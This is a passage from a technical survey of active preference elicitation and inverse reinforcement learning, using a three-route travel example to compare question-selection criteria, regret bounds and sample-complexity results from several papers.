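Suppose instead that f is 1 if two values of w have the same best route and 0 if not. If a traveller who never errs is asked to choose between Safe and Middle, the answer is Safe with probability 37.5%, and all remaining values of w then have the same best route. If the answer is Middle, the best route is Middle with probability 47% and Fast with probability 53%, so two draws of w agree about half the time. The overall chance of agreement is 69%, compared with 59% if the question is about Safe and Fast, so this measure selects the same first question as the current-solution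 strategy.

### The last question and the first

The best question also depends on how many more questions the machine can ask. Viappiani and Boutilier use the expected value of information, which is how much an answer improves the expected reward of the option the machine will then choose. The table compares this criterion with the others when all values of w are equally likely and the traveller never errs.

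| Criterion | Safe or Fast | Safe or Middle | Middle or Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sum of regrets before the answer (higher is better) | 14 | 5.33 | 3.75 |
| Chance that two draws agree on the route after the answer (higher is better) | 59% | 69% | 67% |
| Average regret between two draws after the answer (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Average regret of the machine's best choice after the answer (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

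If the machine must choose a route after a single answer, it should ask about Safe and Fast. Either answer leaves some doubt, but the possible loss is small. Choosing questions by maximum regret is therefore better when the machine can ask only one, but worse when it can keep asking until it is certain.

Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the best set of k options to recommend, from which the person will take their favourite, is also the best set to ask about. This holds for both expected value and worst-case regret, and they find that the result is robust to errors in the answers.

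On the map, a traveller who can choose between Safe and Fast has an average cost of 3.25, compared with 3.44 for Safe and Middle and 3.67 for Middle and Fast. A recommender therefore does not have to make worse suggestions to learn more from the next choice. Finding the best set to recommend is also easier than calculating the value of each possible question. The theorem covers only the next question, so it does not determine how to begin a longer sequence.

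### Learning in one domain for use in another

The measure f can also reflect the situations in which the machine will later act. Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of it. The first measures how well each reward function predicts the choices the other would make, the second uses EPIC distance, and the third compares reward functions by the ρ-projection. For the first and third, the designer supplies trajectories from the domain where the machine will work, while the questions come from a domain where answers are easier to collect.

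They ran three experiments with simulated answers, of which about 95% matched the true reward function.

- In an artificial task with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the new domain. Over 50 random sets of weights, the prediction and ρ-projection versions clearly outperformed information gain on both of their measures, and each version did best on its own.
- In a feeding task, the machine had to learn where a patient wanted the spoon. The questions showed one model of robot arm and the learned reward was for another. All three versions outperformed information gain over 100 runs.
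- In a language task, the machine learned a measure of writing quality from comments in a Reddit forum about pets' health and applied it to a philosophy forum. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as sentiment and readability. Both versions tested outperformed information gain over 50 runs, but the prediction version also won on the ρ-projection measure.

Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% in predicted choices and in distances between reward functions, not in the reward of a trained policy. None of the experiments used regret as f or included the maximum-regret method. The experiments show that questions should suit the domain of use, but not how much better the resulting behaviour would be.

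Choosing questions one at a time has a performance guarantee only for some measures. If the expected agreement never falls and is adaptively submodular, this greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible improvement. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that the usual criteria lack this property. This may explain the result in the language task, because choosing the best next question for a measure need not give the best sequence of questions.

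### Information about the difference between two policies

In the maximum regret method, people compare complete paths that might be optimal. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) separates the policies that the machine needs to distinguish from the questions it asks, so the questions can also be about single states or short clips.

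In one example, a robot can take four steps to collect food for a person. Two policies might be optimal. Both collect a cherry and neither collects a pear, but one collects an apple and the other collects corn. A method that learns all the rewards equally well asks the person to rate all four foods. To choose between the policies, the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn.

Their method, IDRL, first draws several reward functions from the machine's probability distribution and trains a policy on each. It then proceeds in two steps:

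1. Find the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
2. Ask the question with the largest information gain about that difference.

The difference in expected return between two policies is (d₁ − d₂) · r, where d₁ and d₂ are the policies' occupancy measures and r lists the rewards. If the distribution over rewards is Gaussian, the first step is to choose the pair of policies with the largest variance in this difference, and the second is to choose the question that leaves the smallest variance.

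Suppose that the rewards of the foods are independent, that each has variance v, and that a rating has error variance σ². Rating food s then reduces the variance of the difference by

(d₁(s) − d₂(s))² v² / (v + σ²).

For the cherry and the pear, d₁ and d₂ are equal, so their ratings would contribute nothing.

Lindner and colleagues choose questions to learn about the difference in reward between policies. If the machine instead chose questions by information gain about which policy is optimal, it would have to keep a probability for every possible policy, and it would ask questions just to separate policies that earn almost the same reward. Using the difference in reward reduces the second problem, because that difference has little variance when two policies earn nearly equal rewards under every plausible reward function.

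In the simulated driving task, IDRL learned slightly faster than choosing questions by information gain about the reward. The difference was much larger for simulated robots that had to walk or swim along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table gives the regret after 20 ratings of short clips.

| Method | Swimming robot | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
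| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions by information gain did no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions over the whole corridor. IDRL's first questions were about clips near the start, and later ones were about clips farther along as the learned policy began to move. Its reward function was accurate enough in the places that determined what the robot did, though not necessarily more accurate overall.

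IDRL requires much more computation than the simpler methods. With 20 policy updates, a run took about 40 hours instead of two to three. Updating the policies just once reduced this to about 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the walking one.

Lindner and colleagues also tested a neural network version on eight standard control tasks, with 1,400 comparisons per task. It learned faster on average, but while it was clearly better in a hopping task, it was about equal in one walking task and worse than random questions in HalfCheetah. The clips available for comparison may explain part of this variation, since clips from the candidate policies usually helped, but not always.

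IDRL is also limited to learning for one environment. If someone opens a passage to the pear, the robot cannot tell whether to change its route because it has no rating for the pear. Lindner and colleagues suggest choosing questions for a range of environments instead.

### Choosing treatments from preferences

A doctor may also have to choose between treatments that each have several good and bad effects. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) studies two treatments for Parkinson's disease, levodopa and dopamine agonists. Cohort data provide estimates of how each treatment affects 13 outcomes, such as tremor, sleep and cognition. Clinicians compare two outcome profiles at a time to determine which combination of outcomes is better.

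For patients with characteristics x, let Ψ(x) be the probability that a clinician would prefer a random outcome under the agonist to a random outcome under levodopa. The best policy is to give the agonist when Ψ(x) is above one half. A wrong choice has a regret of |2Ψ(x) − 1|, so regret is greatest when one drug is clearly preferred. Giordani and colleagues choose the comparison with the largest information gain about Ψ(x), averaged over the patients to be treated.

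In their example, a treatment affects two outcomes, mobility and pain relief, in a group of similar patients. For half of the group, it improves both. For the other half, it improves mobility but makes pain worse by the same amount. Asking about pain relief alone gives some information about the preferred treatment in each half. But learning that pain relief matters more makes the treatment look better for the first half and worse by the same amount for the second. If the initial distribution treats the two outcomes symmetrically, the answer gives no information about Ψ, which concerns the whole group.

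Giordani and colleagues tested the method on a partly simulated group of 2,000 patients. They varied the size of the treatment effect and compared criteria that targeted different quantities. The table shows the mean squared error in Ψ, multiplied by 1,000, after 80 comparisons.

| What the questions try to learn | Tiny effect | Mild effect | Strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random questions) | 2.9 | 10.6 | 24.3 |
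| The whole preference rule | 1.3 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| Individual preferences between treatment outcomes | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Ψ for the target patients | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

When the treatment effect was strong, the resulting policy had a regret of 0.003 for questions about Ψ, 0.024 for questions about individual preferences and 0.053 for questions about the whole rule. All three were about equally good when the effect was tiny, because the outcomes of the two treatments hardly differed.

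The methods differed much less in their accuracy on held-out comparisons. When the effect was mild, their accuracies were within about one percentage point of each other from 80 comparisons onward. A test of predicted answers would therefore have missed most of the difference in treatment decisions.

Some of the method's questions still gather information that does not affect a decision. If Ψ is certainly above 0.8 for a group, its exact value does not change the treatment, but learning it still adds to the information gain. The simulated clinician also answered according to the kind of model that the learner assumed. Real clinicians disagree with one another, and Giordani and colleagues warn that the learned preferences may be less accurate for groups that are rare among the target patients.

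*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) also evaluates a learned policy by its regret, which is the difference in average preference score between that policy and the best one in a class fixed in advance. If the class includes every way of assigning options to cases, the best policy chooses the best option in each case. With a narrower class, a policy can have zero regret and still make poor choices, since it only has to match the best policy in the class.

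### Studies with people

Regan and Boutilier, Wilde and colleagues, Lindner and colleagues, Ellis and colleagues, and Giordani and colleagues all used simulated answers. Wilde and colleagues named a user study as future work. Outside robotics, real users had already answered regret-based questions. In *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) studied 40 people using a system that helps students find rental housing. They examined how well the questions led to near-optimal choices and whether people understood and accepted minimax regret.

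Recent studies in robot learning use related measures. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) analysed data from 101 online participants and measured the robot's expected regret under its probability distribution for the weights. It isolated each participant's contribution by adding up the fall in regret over that person's own rounds.

*CRED* (2026) tested a method that designs the scenes in its questions as well as the trajectories. Participants answered six questions per task about a robot working at a table or finding its way outdoors. They rated the method's comparisons easier than those of two alternatives (6.0 against 4.5 and 5.0) and less mentally demanding.

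Because a person's true weights are hidden, the *CRED* study told participants what to care about, for example that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy there. Merker and colleagues showed participants three trajectories chosen under the true reward function before asking ten questions per task. Such studies test how well people can pass on a preference they have been given. A person's own preferences may be less consistent, or may depend on something the features leave out.

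People can instead judge the behaviour that results from their own answers, as in the study by Bıyık and colleagues. The same test could show whether maximum-regret questions lead to behaviour that people prefer.

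## How many answers or demonstrations are needed

Estimating the weights accurately usually takes more answers than finding the best route. Suppose a traveller never errs and the machine can ask them to compare any two routes, including hypothetical ones. Each answer can then halve the range of possible values of w, so seven answers can narrow its width from 1 to less than 0.01. Finding the best of the three routes takes at most two answers.

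Narrowing each of d weights from a range of 1 to a range of ε shrinks the volume of possible weight vectors from 1 to εᵈ. Even a well-chosen question only halves that volume, so the machine needs about d · log₂(1/ε) answers, or 27 for four weights and ε = 0.01. Finding the right one among N equally likely equivalence regions takes at least log₂ N answers on average, or about 10 for a thousand regions. The actual number can be much higher, as with the 50 inspection sites that took 49 questions.

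The advantage of looking only for the best behaviour shrinks when there are very many regions. Suppose a task consists of 20 separate choices between two actions, and each choice has its own weight, which is positive if the first action is better. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible policies, and finding the best one takes 20 answers. Fixing all 20 weights to within 0.01 takes 133 answers. Here both numbers grow in proportion to the number of weights.

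### Close calls

If people follow the Boltzmann model, both aims require more answers. For a traveller with β = 1 and w near 0.375 who answers the question about Safe and Middle n times, the standard error of the estimated w is about 1/(4√n), so a standard error of 0.005 takes 2,500 answers. Making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many answers, compared with three or four more when the traveller answers without errors.

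The number of answers needed to find the best route depends on how close the traveller's w is to a boundary. With β = 10 and w = 0.36, the majority of nine answers about Safe and Middle is right 96% of the time. With w = 0.374, the machine needs about 1,700 answers to be right 95% of the time. Halving the distance to the boundary roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. But a wrong choice this close to a boundary causes very little regret, so a machine that accepts a small regret can stop asking much earlier.

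Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study how to divide a person's answers among many questions when only some of the questions have options with nearly equal rewards. They want to identify the better option in every question with high probability. Their main example has d questions, each about a different weight. The two options differ in reward by 1 in every question except the last, where they differ by a small ε. A question with a difference of Δ needs about 1/Δ² answers.

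One common criterion picks the question whose difference in reward has the widest confidence interval, even if that interval already excludes zero and the question is settled. The machine therefore asks all the questions almost equally often until the last unsettled one has received the 1/ε² answers it needs. By then each of the others has received about as many, so the total is of order d/ε².

Zhao and Jun subtract the size of the estimated difference from the half-width of the interval. Once a question is settled, the result is negative and the machine stops asking it. The easy questions are settled after a few answers each, so the total number of answers is on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 20 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 120 answers instead of 2,000.

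This result covers only that example. For a second, more complicated algorithm, Zhao and Jun prove a limit that depends on the differences in reward in each problem. They also prove that no equally reliable method can improve much on the main term of that limit, unless some of those differences are very large.

Zhao and Jun still aim for a complete ranking, so their algorithms, like those that maximise information gain, can use answers to rank Safe against Fast even when Middle is clearly the best route. They object to judging a reward model only by the response it scores highest, because it could score the best of three responses highest and still rank the other two in the wrong order. They leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

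### The smallest set of demonstrations

A demonstration can replace several answers. A traveller who takes Middle shows in one journey that it is at least as good as both Safe and Fast. In a task with many steps, a demonstration gives one inequality for each alternative action b in each state s that the expert passes through:

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Here a is the action the expert took, and μ(s, a) lists the discounted features the expert can expect after taking a in s.

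Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the fewest demonstrations that determine the equivalence region of the expert's policy, which they call its behavioural equivalence class. They treat this as a set cover problem. Inequalities define the region, each demonstration supplies some of them, and the chosen demonstrations must together supply them all. Finding the exact minimum is hard, but a greedy method that repeatedly adds the demonstration supplying the most missing inequalities comes close.

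Some demonstrations are much more useful than others. In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, a grid has six cells, some white and one grey, and the expert avoids the grey cell. If a demonstration starts where the grey cell offers no shortcut, it doesn't show whether grey is worse than white. A demonstration from the top right corner, where the expert detours around the grey cell, determines the whole region.

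The teacher in this problem already knows the expert's policy, but an active learner has to choose its questions without knowing it, so we shouldn't expect the learner to need fewer demonstrations than the best teacher would give. Brown and Niekum use their method to estimate this lower limit.

They also criticise an earlier teaching method, by Cakmak and Lopes, that adds demonstrations until the volume of possible weights is small. A small volume does not guarantee a small regret, and the right threshold differs from task to task. Even stopping when the volume reaches zero can be too early. Suppose a traveller cares about time, risk and tolls, and takes Safe one day and Middle the next because they are equally good. The weights must then lie on the plane where the two routes tie. This plane has zero volume, but it contains weight vectors that give tolls different importance.

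### All the reward functions that fit

When the reward can be any function of states and actions, the equivalence region becomes the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes the expert's policy optimal. Metelli and others proposed in 2021 that a learner should estimate this whole set instead of picking one member by a rule of thumb. For a task with a fixed number of steps, a reward function belongs to the set exactly when

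r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s, a),

where V can be any function of the state and the step, and A is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for the rest. The terms with V and the term A are the two parts of a normal cone, potential shaping and lower rewards for unused actions.

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) measures the error in an estimated set of reward functions by its Hausdorff distance from the true set. This is the largest distance from any reward function in either set to the nearest one in the other. Suppose a traveller takes Middle, so w lies between 0.375 and 0.667. An observer who believes that Safe takes 9.5 units of time instead of 9 puts the lower limit at 0.353, so the Hausdorff distance between the two ranges is 0.022.

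With H steps, S states and A actions, Metelli and colleagues prove that any learner may need a number of samples of the order of

(H³SA/ε²) · (ln(1/δ) + S)

to get within ε of the true set with probability 1 − δ. Each sample shows what the expert does in a state and where an action leads. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this number, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of steps therefore requires eight times as many samples.

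Much of this effort goes into learning the environment. The learner also needs to know which actions the expert ever takes, but not how often. On a known map, a single journey by a traveller who always takes the same route determines the feasible set. If that route is Middle, w could be anywhere between 0.375 and 0.667, and a thousand more journeys would not narrow that range, so a good estimate of the set can still leave the reward uncertain.

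Restricting the reward functions can make the estimate unstable. Suppose the reward may depend only on whether the traveller arrives on time, and the traveller chooses a bus that is on time 50.1% of the time over one that is on time 50% of the time. The traveller must then like punctuality at least as much as lateness. An observer who estimates 49.9% for the first bus concludes that the traveller likes lateness at least as much as punctuality. Metelli and colleagues use a similar example to prove that, with rewards between −1 and 1, the distance between the true and estimated sets of compatible rewards can stay at 1 or more, however small the error in the probabilities. If the reward may also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for taking the first bus explains the choice, and the two sets stay close.

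### How the distance changes the guarantee

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) points out that the Hausdorff distance between two sets of reward functions depends on the distance used between individual reward functions. Metelli and colleagues mainly use the largest difference in reward over all states, actions and steps, including states that no policy reaches. A learner can sample such states with a simulator, but not from recorded trajectories alone.

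Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore compare two reward functions by the value they give to a policy π, averaged over the states that π visits. They pair each reward function with the one in the other set that has the same V and A, rather than with the nearest one, so their distance is at least as large as the Hausdorff distance. It also detects errors that an earlier measure does not detect because that measure takes too little account of the estimated transition probabilities. For some pairs of problems, their distance is 1 when the earlier measure gives 0.

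A small distance in this sense does not by itself lead to good behaviour. The learned reward that led onto the ice track was exactly right for the new road, so its distance from the true reward, measured along the best policy, was zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore add the condition that the estimate must never exceed the true reward, as it did on the ice. If the estimate is within ε of the truth on the best policy and the machine plans perfectly, its regret is then at most ε:

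1. The true value of the machine's policy is at least its estimated value.
2. Its estimated value is at least that of the best policy, since the machine chose it.
3. The estimated value of the best policy is at most ε below the true one.

Their algorithm meets the condition by subtracting a penalty wherever data are scarce. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) likewise uses a distance between reward functions that limits how much the resulting policy can lose.

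### Demonstrators who are imperfect or still learning

Kim and colleagues judge the remaining set of reward functions by regret, which is how much the truly best behaviour could lose under any reward function in the set. Regret is zero if that behaviour is optimal for all of them, even if the reward functions differ greatly.

Their first guarantee requires demonstrators whose behaviour, perhaps after averaging, is close to the best, while the second requires only that they be bad in sufficiently different ways. Suppose two people both have w = 0.43. One takes Safe out of habit and loses 0.44, and the other takes Fast and loses 1.42. If the machine knows that the first person loses at most 0.5 and the second at most 1.5, it can infer from the first journey that w is at most 0.438 and from the second that w is at least 0.417. Middle is the best route for every w in that range, although neither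 person took it.

The result depends on how tight the limits are. With looser limits of 1 and 2 on the losses, w could be anywhere from 0.357 to 0.5, and Safe might be best. Limits that are too low are worse, because they can exclude the true weights. Kim and colleagues assume that someone supplies correct limits.

People who are still learning present a different problem because their behaviour improves over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed, for a single repeated choice, that a learner whose average regret shrinks towards zero may reveal only which action is best. Their guarantee for predicting good actions also covers tasks with several states. An observer who assumes the learner's latest action in each state is best has a total loss at most one unit per state higher than the learner's. With 20 states and a learner who loses 100 units over 10,000 steps, the observer loses at most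 120.

An observer can infer the rewards themselves from how often the learner takes each action, if the learner follows a Boltzmann model and its own estimates converge to the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method when the sum of the rewards is fixed.

### What several tasks reveal

Each new task has its own equivalence regions, and the true weights must lie in the region that matches the observed choice in every task. Suppose a traveller takes Middle on the usual map, so w is between 0.375 and 0.667. When Middle is closed, the traveller takes Safe, which lowers the upper limit to 0.5. Later, Middle reopens along with the version of Valley that has a risk of 2.7, and the traveller takes Middle again, which raises the lower limit to 0.394.

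The combined regions get smaller as the tasks become more varied. If 99 maps have their boundaries at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, they divide the range of w into 100 parts. Finding the best route on every map then takes seven answers, the same number as finding w to within 0.01.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that when every state has its own reward, a machine that can choose the environments can remove every ambiguity in the reward function except positive scaling and an added constant. These two always remain because they never change behaviour. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such a machine can learn everything about the weight vector w except its length, provided that the tasks vary every feature independently.

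Their method first finds the best and worst states by having the person choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament. It then offers a choice in every other state between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Each new environment changes the odds of the gamble, which halves the range of possible values for each state. With 100 states, about 21 environments are enough to place each state on a scale from 0 to 1 to within 0.01. So few are needed because each demonstration shows the person's choice in every state.

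Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who can only build walls in a grid of 100 cells. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts got some cell's reward wrong by more than 5. An agent that always walks to the most valuable cell reveals little about the others until a wall makes that cell too far away. Amin and Singh also prove that, for a restricted choice of environments, greedily removing the most volume needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best strategy. But this guarantee is about volume, which has the weakness Brown and Niekum describe.

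Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a machine that must act in each task before the person shows anything. The person steps in only if the machine's regret exceeds ε. The machine keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the weights still possible and acts on the weights at its centre. Each mistake rules out one side of a plane through the centre, and the machine then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. With four weights, this reduces the volume by at least 10%. The true weights and those very close to them always remain, so the volume cannot shrink forever. The total number of mistakes is at most

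2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε),

which is 175 for four weights and ε = 0.1. This holds even if an adversary chooses the tasks.

| Who chooses the tasks | What the person shows | Order of the number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The machine, with any transition probabilities | The whole policy | log(d/ε) |
| The machine, with any extra payments for being in a state | How often the best policy visits each state | log(1/ε) |
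| An adversary | The same, after each mistake | At most d² log(d/ε); no method guarantees fewer than d log(1/ε) |
| An adversary | One trajectory after each mistake | At most d²/ε², times a logarithm |

The results in the first two rows guarantee accurate rewards, while those in the last two guarantee only that the machine makes few mistakes. If the same task comes up every day, the machine learns nothing new after the first demonstration, but it needs no more information to do that task well. Amin and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that once no possible task could cause another mistake, the machine's weights must be within ε of the true ones. Good behaviour therefore requires accurate weights only when the machine might face any possible task.

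Data from one environment cannot replace data from a variety of environments. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, a reward function learned under one set of transition probabilities may give the wrong optimal policy under another. More data also cannot correct the experts' errors. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the learner observes experts in K environments. If each expert's value can differ from the best by up to ε, the guarantee loosens by 2Kε, however many samples the learner collects.

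### How much precision is worth paying for

Suppose a machine must ask all its questions before it is told which journeys it will make. Each journey offers two routes, which tie at a value of w equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. As with Safe and Middle, the regret from choosing the wrong route is eight times the distance between the true w and the tie. If the traveller always answers correctly and the machine has narrowed w to a range of width Δ, acting on the midpoint gives an average regret of Δ²/3 per journey. Δ starts at 1 and each answer halves it, so the nth answer reduces the average regret by 1/4ⁿ per journey.

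If answering a question costs the traveller 0.01, three questions are worth asking for a single journey and eight for a thousand. The seventh answer, which brings the range below 0.01, is worth getting only if the machine will make at least 164 journeys. If every journey is instead on the usual map with three routes, a third answer is worth nothing, even over a million journeys.
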